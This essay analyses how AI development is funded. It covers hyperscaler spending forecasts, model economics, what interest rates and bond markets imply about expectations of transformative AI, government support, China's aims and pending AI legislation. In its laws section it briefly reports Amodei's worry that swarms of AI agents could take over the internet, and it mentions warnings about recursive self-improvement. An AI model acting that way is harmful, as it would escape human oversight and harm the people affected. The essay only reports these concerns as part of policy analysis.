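The rating agency Moody's and the Bank of England warned about the financial risks of AI spending before it doubled in 2026. In September 2025, Moody's warned that Oracle's new AI contracts depended on a small number of customers. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025 cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half of the money coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. The Bank warned that a fall in the value of AI companies could therefore cause losses for lenders as well as shareholders. Both institutions were concerned that a crash would do more damage as the industry borrowed more, though neither predicted one.

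Morgan Stanley is more optimistic. It expects data-centre spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta to rise by about 60 per cent, from $917 billion in 2026 to $1.47 trillion in 2027, and then by only 12 per cent, to $1.64 trillion in 2028. The bank attributes the slower growth in 2028 to shortages of chips, land, power and workers, and to construction that companies have already brought forward to meet demand up to 2029. It doesn't expect demand to peak. Its 2026 figure is well above the companies' own guidance, so it probably includes sites that they lease.

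The research firm TrendForce also forecasts growth of 60 per cent in 2027 for nine companies, four of them Chinese. Its earlier forecast was 50 per cent, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

Morgan Stanley expects the four companies to rely less on borrowing as their operating cash flow rises from $739 billion in 2026 to $1.23 trillion in 2028 and their need for new debt falls from $238 billion to $90 billion a year. But cash flow and new debt would cover only $1.32 trillion of the $1.64 trillion in spending in 2028, so about $320 billion would have to come from landlords, partners or existing savings. If other investors borrow to pay for leased sites, the industry's debt could keep growing while the four companies borrow less.

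The bank also benefits when investors are confident about AI, because underwriters then earn more. It was one of the two lead underwriters of Anthropic's share sale and was helping to lead OpenAI's preparations for a listing. Its forecast could still be right, and a bank trying only to promote AI would be unlikely to predict that growth will slow sharply, so the forecast deserves less suspicion than the bank's estimates of the profit from AI.

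### What buyers get for their money

Capital spending can pay off only if AI does work that customers value. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, about twice the score of Anthropic's previous model. Customers now have a much better reason to pay for general ability than they did a year ago. But about six in ten projects will still not be good enough, and somebody has to check the work to identify them.

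Studies of programmers show that much of AI's benefit can be lost before a product is finished. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes they proposed doubled, and the company did not later reverse a larger share of them.

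The two results are compatible, because writing code is only one step in making software. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and persuade somebody to use the product. In a simple model of automation with fixed proportions, output rises by 30 per cent when machines take over about 23 per cent of the work. If Demirer and colleagues' result is typical, customers will eventually question paying for so much more code. They may also reorganise their work to make use of the extra code, which usually takes years.

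So far, customers have mostly bought more. By September 2026, those who were already buying from Anthropic a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Morgan Stanley found that about a quarter of S&P 500 companies could quantify their gains from generative AI in mid-2026, up from 14 per cent a year before. The rest either weren't measuring gains or had none to report, and some of their spending must still be experimental.

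### Falling prices and cheaper models

Competition is already pushing prices down. Price cuts on new models and negotiated discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. Without them, its revenue would have been about 3.5 per cent higher. OpenAI won back customers in the same months, partly through "aggressive price cuts", according to The Straits Times. Competition has therefore started to lower capture, but on these figures it explains only a small part of the fall in Anthropic's margin, which was mostly due to expensive computing.

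A longer price war would do much more harm. If sellers with a 50 per cent margin cut prices by 30 per cent and sold the same amount at the same cost, their margin would fall to about 29 per cent, roughly the margin in the right-hand column of the earlier table. Falling costs can offset this. Meta told investors that it expects to make Muse, its personal agent, more than ten times cheaper to run within a year.

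Open-weight models add to the pressure, since any cloud company can run them without paying the developer for each use. The best are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed models. In December 2026 Amazon released an American open-weight model, Ergo. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65 per cent of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. Amazon is also one of Anthropic's main suppliers and investors, so laboratories will face competition even from their partners.

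Whether customers switch depends on what a failure costs them. If the stronger model costs $1 a task and Ergo costs 10 cents, the stronger model costs $90 more per 100 tasks and avoids 20 failures. It is therefore the better buy whenever a failure costs more than $4.50, which is far less than the cost of an hour of a programmer's time. Cheap models should therefore take over work where mistakes are harmless or easy to spot, while the leading laboratories keep the valuable work as long as they stay clearly ahead. A laboratory that stopped investing would probably lose that advantage within months, so even a developer interested only in profit has a reason to keep paying for research.

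The profit also depends on who owns the data centre. Morgan Stanley estimates a yearly return on capital of up to 46 per cent for a company that sells access to its own models from its own sites, 31 per cent for a cloud company that rents out chips and 25 per cent for a laboratory that rents them. All three look high for an industry in which OpenAI loses more than it earns. The ranking is more believable than the exact figures, and it favours Google and Meta over laboratories that rent chips.

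### Shortages of chips, memory and buildings

In late 2026 many buyers wanted more computing than they could get. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside companies delivered data-centre capacity late, and its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply. Anthropic's $5.0 billion bill for short-term computing is further evidence of scarcity, because booking the same computing years ahead is much cheaper. Shortages protect the owners of existing chips and make a sudden glut less likely for now. They also push laboratories into long contracts that would hurt them if demand fell.

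Memory is especially scarce. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29 per cent more in 2026, and shipments of phones and personal computers to fall by about 14 per cent. AI companies are therefore getting some of their extra hardware by outbidding the makers of other products.

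Shortages also threaten Morgan Stanley's forecast that the four largest companies will increase their computing capacity from 36 gigawatts in 2025 to 144 gigawatts in 2028. The additional 108 gigawatts would use about as much electricity as 86 million American homes. Dividing the bank's spending forecast for those three years by the added capacity gives about $37 billion per gigawatt, almost exactly Epoch AI's estimate of the current cost. The forecast therefore allows for little increase in hardware costs, and if memory prices keep rising, the same money will build fewer data centres.

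## What share prices, interest rates and investment plans imply

A company that orders a data centre will lose money if AI disappoints, and so will an investor who buys its shares. Economists can therefore infer the returns people expect from the prices they pay. For example, if a company requires a 15 per cent return and pays $100 for a machine that lasts one year, its managers presumably expect the machine to earn at least $115. The method only works if economists can account for everything else that affects the price, such as competition and people's dislike of risk.

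### The gain that would justify the spending

Wachter and Wachter apply this reasoning to the five technology companies whose capital expenditure they had added up. In their model, companies add capital, such as chips and buildings, until the last dollar only just earns the required return. The best amount of capital is then

K = z × (α × Ω / (r + δ))^(1/(1 − α))

Here z is the productivity of the AI sector and α is capital's share of its income, which they set at one third. The required return r is 15 per cent a year, and δ, the share of capital that wears out or becomes obsolete each year, is 25 per cent. The term Ω represents the chance of a productivity boom. If productivity has a probability p of rising by a factor B next year,

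Ω = (1 − p) + p × B^(1 − α)

When no boom is likely, Ω is 1 and the best amount of capital rises in proportion to productivity. Wachter and Wachter use this relationship to estimate how large a boom managers think has already happened. If the $155 billion the companies spent in 2022 only replaced a quarter of their capital, they owned $620 billion in capital. They were on course to spend $2,452 billion between 2024 and 2027.

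A 2.7-fold increase in capital would account for that total. The companies would spend about $155 billion replacing old equipment in the first year, $1,050 billion on expansion and $1,250 billion on three more years of replacement. Managers are therefore investing as if the AI sector had become about 2.7 times as productive, or 2.2 times if capital loses only 15 per cent of its value a year. If the true gain is smaller, some of the investment will lose money.

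The calculation assumes that managers were responding only to a boom that had already happened, but under the same formula other beliefs could explain the same investment. If managers also saw a 50 per cent chance of an equal boom the following year, a 1.9-fold gain so far would justify the same amount of capital. No gain so far and a 50 per cent chance of a nearly fivefold gain the following year would also justify it. We therefore can't tell from spending alone whether managers were confident in today's AI or hoping for a much better successor.

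Fear of rivals distorts the estimate too. Suppose two cloud companies each sell $100 billion of computing a year, and each builds enough to sell $200 billion because it expects to take the other's customers. In the model, this would appear as a large rise in productivity, although the market hasn't grown. Wachter and Wachter respond by repeating the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied gain ranges from 2.0-fold at Amazon to 6.1-fold at Oracle. However, this only shows that each company expects its own business to grow, possibly in part by taking customers from rivals. The estimate could also be too low, if managers invest too little because they dislike risk or want to keep prices high.

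### The chance of further booms

For 2029 and 2030, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50 per cent chance each year of another 2.7-fold boom. In 2028, before anyone knows whether the first will happen, Ω rises from 1 to

0.5 + 0.5 × 2.69^(2/3) = 1.47

Raising 1.47 to the power 1.5 gives 1.78, so the best amount of capital rises from $1,669 billion to $2,966 billion. If companies could build it all at once, they would spend $1,715 billion in 2028, including what they spend to replace old equipment. If no boom followed, they would spend only $741 billion in 2029. A sharp fall in spending could therefore be a sensible response to one disappointing year.

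The two chances produce three scenarios. The last column of the table gives the yearly spending needed to maintain the capital afterwards.

| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | Extra growth in GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output | Yearly investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5.4 points | 8.0% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.7 points | 19.0% | $1,186 billion |
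| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58.2 points | 38.7% | $3,192 billion |

The paper's introduction puts extra growth in the singularity scenario at about 40 percentage points, but its abstract and results table give 58. The lower figure may be AI's share of output, 38.7 per cent, given by mistake. The 58-point figure is slightly high for 2030, because it assumes that companies have finished building the extra data centres.

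Both scenarios are milder than their names suggest. From 2024 to 2030, AI adds an average of 8.3 percentage points a year to growth in the singularity scenario and 0.8 in the moderate one. Wachter and Wachter calculate that Amodei's "country of geniuses", which they interpret as 300 million extra workers producing $52 trillion a year, would require roughly one more boom than the singularity scenario includes.

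The moderate scenario matters most for funding because spending would fall even though AI had succeeded commercially. Without another boom, the companies would need to invest only $441 billion a year after 2030, about 40 per cent of the $1,090 billion forecast for 2027.

Wachter and Wachter set the probability of a boom at 50 per cent because that represents the greatest possible uncertainty. The 25 per cent chance of a singularity follows from that choice. The probabilities in the table don't come from market prices or company plans, so they are not evidence of what investors believe.

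Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate the chance of a boom after 2030. In May 2026, companies in the S&P 500 index of large American companies paid dividends worth 1.06 per cent of their share prices. They assume that investors require a return of about 8 per cent after inflation, so the other 7 per cent has to come from growth in dividends. A boom adds 169 per cent to productivity, so a yearly chance of about 4 per cent would produce average growth of 7 per cent.

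This estimate attributes all growth in the dividends of 500 companies to AI. If 2 percentage points of that growth would have happened without AI, and companies returned another 1.5 per cent a year to shareholders by buying back shares, the estimated chance of a boom would be only about 2 per cent. But if AI accounts for only part of these companies' business, that part must grow faster, which would raise the estimate.

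### Interest rates and radical change

Interest rates provide a separate test, because they depend on how rich everyone expects to be and not on which company wins. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in a forum post, which they developed into *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. In both cases borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract savings. The standard formula, with a term for extinction added, is

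real interest rate = impatience + η × growth + yearly chance of extinction

The real interest rate is the rate after inflation, and η, as in GATE, measures how fast extra consumption loses value. If impatience is 1 per cent, η is 1 and growth is 2 per cent, the real rate is 3 per cent. If growth were instead certain to be 30 per cent, the real rate would be 31 per cent.

When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or investors were badly underestimating it.

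Rates have risen considerably since then. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75 per cent, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He still thought this was far below the rate one would see if investors expected 30 per cent growth. EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) puts the 10-year real rate at 2.91 per cent at the start of December.

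However, long-term rates are much less informative about a small chance of very rapid growth than about a near-certainty of it. The table shows the 30-year real rate when investors see some chance that growth will jump to 30 per cent a year, assuming the same values for impatience, η and ordinary growth as before.

| Chance of the jump | 30-year rate if it would come in 20 years | 30-year rate if it would come in 10 years |
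|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 12.3% | 21.7% |

A 10 per cent chance of explosive growth has little effect on interest rates because savers still want their money in the other 90 per cent of cases. It can reduce the value of a bond that pays out in 30 years by at most a tenth, which adds about 0.35 percentage points to the yearly rate. A 10 per cent chance of extinction within 30 years has the same effect. Rates near 3 per cent are therefore good evidence that most investors don't confidently expect explosive growth or extinction, but investors may still see a large enough chance of either to justify a lot of research.

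The table also shows how easily other influences on real rates could mislead. If AI explained just one percentage point of the recent rise, that would imply investors saw a better than one in four chance of explosive growth within 20 years. But Halperin thinks central banks' fight against inflation probably explains the whole rise, in which case the rise would not be evidence about AI.

The yield on 30-year US government bonds, not adjusted for inflation, rose from 4.6 per cent in February 2026 to 5.7 per cent in early October and was 5.3 per cent in late November, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). Richmond (2026), in *30-Year Treasury Yield Hits Highest Level Since 2007*, blames AI spending and government deficits for the rise up to August. A Reuters column suggests that bond investors may be responding to larger AI spending plans, but also points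 to inflation caused by expensive oil. Kiplinger's *The AI Boom Is Fueling The Economy* argues that technology companies' borrowing has pushed up rates. Managers need only expect data centres to be profitable to borrow for them, so this borrowing would raise rates even if nobody expected transformative AI.

Real interest rates rose in November 2026 even though AI shares fell sharply. Inflation-linked government bonds around the world lost 1.9 per cent during the month, while ordinary government bonds lost 0.4 per cent, the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported, and a bond's price falls when its yield rises. If hopes of rapid growth had been keeping real rates high, rates should have fallen along with the shares. The site gives cheaper oil and stricter central banks as other reasons for the gap between the two kinds of bond, so the month's figures aren't decisive, but they don't support the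 idea that AI was the main reason for high real rates.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to the theory because the effect of growth on saving depends on the kind of growth. If growth meant more of today's goods, people might save less. But if it meant new medical treatments that added decades to life, they might save more to be able to afford them. Greater uncertainty also encourages saving, because people who might either become rich or lose their jobs have a reason to prepare for job loss. Interest rates could therefore be low even if people seriously expect transformative AI.

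### Saving to own the machines

People might also save because AI could make their labour worthless. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models an economy in which AI replaces all human workers when it arrives and raises productivity growth to 30 per cent a year. Each household receives a share of the AI labour that depends on its wealth when AI arrives. In the main case, the share is proportional to wealth.

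Every household therefore tries to save more than the others. Since they all save more, nobody's share changes, and they would all be better off if they could agree to save less. Interest rates rise even though savings are plentiful, because only owners of capital, such as factories, receive AI labour. Anyone who lends money instead of buying capital gives up that claim and wants compensation for it.

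The table gives Maresca's starting interest rates for two sets of beliefs about when AI will arrive, one resembling Cotra's forecasts and the other taken from the forecasting site Metaculus.

| Beliefs and allocation of AI labour | One-year rate | 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, equal shares | 3.1% | 7.2% |
| Cotra, in proportion to wealth | 9.9% | 12.2% |
| Metaculus, equal shares | 3.1% | 5.7% |
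| Metaculus, in proportion to wealth | 16.3% | 12.5% |

If people behaved this way, AI investment could continue for years with poor profits, because investors would be buying a place in the future economy as well as a stream of income. Households, like laboratories, would be acting on a fear of being overtaken. But households in the model start by saving about 80 per cent of output, which Maresca admits is extreme, and actual interest rates are far below every 30-year rate in the table. Most people evidently don't hold these beliefs or don't act on them. The motive could still matter among a small group of wealthy investors in AI companies, whose saving is too small to move interest rates much.

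### Market reactions to new models

Too many things affect the general level of interest rates to isolate AI's effect, so some economists look at how rates change around the release of new models. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. It compares changes in US government bond yields around these dates with changes around thousands of sets of randomly chosen dates from the same years.

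Long-term yields fell around the model releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before a release, perhaps because outside testers had already seen the models. Andrews and Farboodi divided the releases by whether Metaculus forecasts for the arrival of general AI had moved earlier or later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where forecasts moved earlier and showed no significant change around the other 13.

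The result is reasonably strong for such a small sample. Adjusted for the number of bonds tested, the chance that random dates would produce an equally extreme result is about 4 per cent over the 15 trading days either side of a release, and 13 per cent over 30 days. For the 17 releases that brought forecasts forward, the chances are 0.7 and 4 per cent. A second test, which allows for laboratories timing their releases in response to each other, gave weaker results.

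The change is in the opposite direction from what Chow and colleagues' argument implies for good news about AI. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. If all 30 releases had lasting effects of that size, they would have reduced expected growth by about 1.5 points in three years. It is hard to believe that investors became that much more pessimistic about growth while AI was improving quickly.

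An extreme outcome could be extinction or an abundance so great that money no longer matters. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), an earlier version of the study, showed that bond prices can't be used to tell the two apart, because a future payment is worthless in both. The later version found that ordinary bonds also changed in price relative to inflation-linked bonds paying out on the same date. A change in the chance of an extreme outcome would affect both kinds of bond equally, so it can't fully explain the price changes.

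Alternatively, AI could make government debt safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, because tax revenue would rise much faster than spending. If investors took full account of this, yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points. If yields respond in proportion to growth, the fall of 0.09 points that the paper reports for 10-year bonds would require only about 0.013 points of extra annual growth. But Congress could use the extra revenue for tax cuts, and full automation could reduce revenue by shifting income from wages to profits, which are taxed more lightly.

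*Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, by the large bond investor PIMCO, attributes about half of the fall in long-term interest rates to a lower term premium, the extra return investors demand for the risk of holding long-term bonds. The rest could come from increased saving. If AI enriches people who already save most of their income, they will have more money to lend, which would push rates down.

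Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of open-weight ones. One would expect this if closed models concentrate the gains among wealthy owners while open models spread them, but the comparison can't prove this is the reason.

Share prices reacted much less. The S&P 500 and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia mostly moved as they would have on random dates. Investors may already have expected the new models, or gains for some companies may have cancelled out losses for others.

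For AI companies that need to borrow, the reaction of corporate bonds matters more. Corporate bond yields fell around the model releases that brought forecasts forward, while the extra interest companies pay compared with the government tended to rise around the disappointing ones. A run of disappointing models could therefore make borrowing more expensive just as AI companies' income weakened.

### How far the signals agree

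| Signal | What it suggests about AI | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending to 2027 | A 2.7-fold gain in the AI sector's productivity | Rivalry, excessive optimism, hope for later gains |
| Share valuations | A chance of about 4% a year of another such gain after 2030 | Ordinary growth, share buybacks |
| Long-term real interest rates | Little confidence in explosive growth or extinction within 30 years | Central banks, deficits, corporate borrowing |
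| Bond yields around model releases | AI progress affects investors' expectations | Safer government debt, more saving |

Current interest rates are mostly compatible with the level of capital spending, even though the spending seems to imply a much more optimistic forecast for AI. The 2.7-fold gain applies to a small sector and would add only about 5 points to GDP by 2030. In Wachter and Wachter's model, with a mid-range level of risk aversion, the moderate scenario raises the real interest rate by just 0.2 points. Even if AI became nearly the whole economy, the rate would rise by only about 0.5 points, because uncertainty would encourage people to save.

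So managers and bond investors may both expect AI to become a large, profitable industry without being confident that it will transform the economy. If so, present funding is less fragile than it would be if it depended on a belief in transformative AI. But funding the much larger projects that might come later would require investors to become more optimistic than they are now.

Share prices are a poor guide to how likely investors think transformative AI is, because they also depend on how much of its value investors expect companies to keep as profit. Anthropic's valuation of $1.5 trillion could reflect a firm expectation of about $97 billion in yearly profit by 2031, if investors require a 10 per cent return and would then pay 25 times profit. On the same assumptions, it could also reflect a 31 per cent chance of $500 billion a year by 2036 (about 1 per cent of the world's wages) and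 no profit otherwise. Investors with the second belief would be much quicker to withdraw if progress stalled.

Doubts about whether anyone will honour property claims after transformative AI would distort interest rates, share prices and investment plans in different directions. If investors saw a one in five chance that a 30-year bond would never pay, its yield would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, which an economist could mistake for an expectation of rapid growth. The same doubt would lower share prices and make investors appear pessimistic about AI profits. Managers with the same doubt would require a higher return before building anything. If they required 20 per cent instead of 15, their current spending would imply a 3.2-fold gain in productivity, not 2.7.

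Investors may also be wrong about an event that has never happened, and those who know better may be unable to correct market prices. Someone convinced that AI will cause explosive growth in ten years could bet on higher interest rates, but would have to keep paying for the bet until other investors agreed. An investor who expected extinction instead could profit only if others became worried beforehand, because nobody could collect afterwards. Long-term rates could therefore stay too low until shortly before transformative AI arrived. AI shares could likewise stay overpriced for years, because an investor who bets against them can run out of money while they are still rising.

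## Governments and laboratories pressing on or holding back

If shareholders and lenders lost confidence in AI, governments might still want it built. Governments benefit from AI in ways that investors can't profit from, and taxpayers can't withdraw their money as shareholders can.

### What a state gains

States value military strength whether or not anyone profits from it. Better code-breaking, cyber-defence or drones are worth paying for largely because a rival lacks them, so fear of being overtaken affects governments even more directly than companies. Prestige is another incentive. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that President Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy.

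AI could also bring growth, which governments can tax. Federal taxes take about 17 per cent of American output, and the United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the country received a quarter of AI's benefits, the federal government would collect a little over 4 per cent of the total, about twice what Nordhaus found that innovators keep. Even without counting gains to citizens, the Treasury would nearly break even in the earlier example of a $1.5 trillion project with a one in ten chance of success, where the break-even share was 4.8 per cent. But it collects the tax whoever pays for the research, so it has little reason to contribute while private investors are willing.

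Many governments also want to depend less on foreign suppliers. Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. A ministry in another country that builds its services on American models has to plan for similar interruptions. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, estimated that technological sovereignty would cost Europe €500 billion or more.

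### What governments have paid for

Direct public spending on AI is small compared with the industry's own. The table compares some large public commitments with the capital expenditure of the four biggest hyperscalers, which was about $2.3 billion a day in the third quarter of 2026.

| Public commitment | Amount | Equivalent in hyperscaler spending |
|---|---|---|
| US grants for chip factories, 2022 | $39 billion | 17 days |
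| China's third national chip fund, 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) | 21 days |
| China's venture fund for advanced technology, 2025 | 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) over 20 years | 60 days |
| US defence contracts with four AI laboratories, 2025 | Up to $0.8 billion | 8 hours |
| EU plan for seven AI gigafactories, 2026 | €30 billion (about $35 billion) | 15 days |

Even these figures overstate public spending on AI. The chip funds pay for chips of every kind, and both the Chinese venture fund and the European plan rely on private partners for much of the money. The gigafactories are large computing centres, and at Epoch AI's price of $38 billion a gigawatt, €30 billion would buy a little less than one gigawatt. Morgan Stanley expects the four hyperscalers to add 108 gigawatts between 2025 and 2028.

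The US government probably helps more through tax relief than through chip grants. Since 2025 companies have been able to deduct the whole cost of new equipment at once instead of over several years. At a tax rate of 21 per cent and a discount rate of 10 per cent, the earlier deduction is worth about 3 per cent of the price. That would be about $12 billion on $400 billion of servers, more than the chip grants average in a year. A company gets this relief only if it has already decided to buy, so the relief would shrink if private spending fell.

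Gulf states invest through sovereign funds and state-backed companies, which makes public and private money hard to separate. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX has bought shares in OpenAI and xAI, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund set up an AI company called Humain in 2025. The same year, the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would cost about $190 billion at Epoch AI's estimated price per gigawatt. These governments want an industry to replace oil, and they have cheap energy and can wait decades for a return.

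### Could public money replace private money?

No government is likely to take over the whole industry's spending. At its peak, NASA received 4.4 per cent of the federal budget. The same share today would be about $310 billion a year, or roughly 40 per cent of what the four hyperscalers expect to spend in 2026. Gulf sovereign funds manage about $5 trillion, enough to match the four companies' spending for almost seven years, but only if the funds sold everything else they own.

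Keeping one research programme alive would be much cheaper. Anthropic owes about $71 billion in contractual payments, mostly for computing, in the year from October 2026. If about two thirds of that goes to research, as it did in the first half of the year, the research would cost under $50 billion. This is about twice NASA's current budget, and a large state could afford it if it considered the matter urgent. The state could also rent chips cheaply after a crash, because their owners would have lost their best customers.

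Speed would be a bigger obstacle to a government rescue than cost. President Biden signed the chip grants into law in August 2022, but the Commerce Department didn't finalise most of the large ones until late 2024. A laboratory that ran out of money would lose its researchers much faster than that, unless the government used emergency powers or bought the company. In November 2025 Trump's AI adviser David Sacks ruled out a federal bailout, saying that if one laboratory failed, others would take its place. That reasoning doesn't hold if investors abandon all the laboratories at once, though it works for a single bankruptcy.

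A government might also rescue the data centres but not the research. In a crash, lenders, pension funds and electricity companies would lose money and ask for help, and none of them needs a better model. So I would expect public money to preserve much more of the existing computing capacity than of the research, unless officials believed a foreign rival was still advancing.

### Is China racing to general AI?

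American officials and companies often justify developing AI quickly by pointing to China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 essay, Amodei rejects a halt to AI development partly because democracies "must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

There is some evidence that China is racing to develop advanced AI. In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's aim was artificial superintelligence, and MiniMax and Z.ai have spent many times their revenue. US laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to a passage from Amodei's essay reposted on LessWrong (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). In many race models, a follower that close behind would keep competing.

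The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mainly about getting factories, hospitals and offices to use AI, with a target of 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and devices by 2027. In 2025 Alibaba planned to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, less than Amazon spent in the third quarter of 2026. Chinese regulators also told large technology companies in 2025 to stop buying some of Nvidia's chips, so that they would use Chinese ones.

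The spending gap is weak evidence of China's intentions because American export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. The small gap between the two countries' models is also weak evidence, since a follower can learn from the leader's results and stay close at low cost. Beijing's instruction to refuse chips is more informative because it was a choice. A government that expected a decisive invention within two or three years would have wanted every chip it could get. In 2025, at least, Beijing seems to have been preparing for a long industrial contest.

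That could have changed since, because the 2026 results are the kind of demonstration that Davidson expected to alert governments. If Beijing began concentrating the country's best chips in one or two laboratories, or stopped its companies from giving away their strongest models, the evidence that China is racing would be much stronger. Until then, Rendall and colleagues' view that China is not bent on racing to superintelligence seems to fit the evidence better, although some Chinese companies clearly want to build it.

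### Talk of general AI as a way to win support

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, argued in 2025 that companies gain public support by talking about AGI. If AGI is always about to arrive, it can justify any present cost, from electricity to subsidies. If another company will build it when one declines, governments feel excused from asking whether anyone should. The institute thinks that warnings of catastrophe also help the companies, by making AI seem all-powerful and encouraging an arms race with China. It cites as a precedent the Strategic Computing Program of the 1980s, which also drew on fear of a foreign rival.

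Other sceptics take a similar view of the laboratories' recent warnings about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, who wrote that the big companies were all joining a "hype train".

Some of this matches what has happened. Basu reports that on 29 September 2026 Trump promised not to "stifle" AI and, hours later, ordered federal agencies to call it "Super Intelligence". He also backed building more data centres that day, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

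But the AI Now Institute also argued that the AGI story hides how shallow existing models are, a claim that the rise in Remote Labor Index scores has since undercut. Investors in the largest companies also seem to be hearing something other than the AGI story, since executives mostly point to customer demand. The institute's argument is more persuasive about subsidies and weak regulation, because officials who accept an exaggerated promise aren't risking their own money, and no customer tests the promise for them.

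### Laws, bills and summits

The main laws in force require developers to disclose and reduce risks but allow them to train any model they can pay for. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Main effect on developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | In force | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force | Assess and reduce the risks of the largest models |
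| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary | Accept outside evaluators and independent board oversight |
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Bill | Face evaluations and possible blocking, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Bill | Get approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Admit government evaluators, bear liability for models' unintended acts, and obey any limits on the growth of capabilities |
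| Manchester Compact | British proposal | Accept human oversight, independent checks and disclosure of risks |

California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic takes in that much in about seven minutes at its October sales rate. The EU's maximum fine, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, would be about $2.4 billion for Anthropic, which is enough to influence the company's decisions.

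Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that all three American proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to limiting the race, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, whereas Amodei worried in September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. The draft also has only one Republican backer, though control in Washington will shift after the November elections.

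A developer loses less under a rule that binds all developers than by holding back alone. Suppose a new model would lead the market for six months before a rival surpasses it. If only its developer has to wait three months for approval, the model leads for only three months. If every developer has to wait three months, the rival is delayed too and the model still leads for six. Companies can therefore sincerely support a law requiring restraint that they would not adopt alone.

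The White House accord is much weaker than any of the bills. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, which Trump called "morally binding". Basu says it formalises self-regulation. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", having said in June that Trump's earlier executive order should require testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The temporary removal of Anthropic's models that month suggests that the executive branch can restrain a company quickly, even without a new law.

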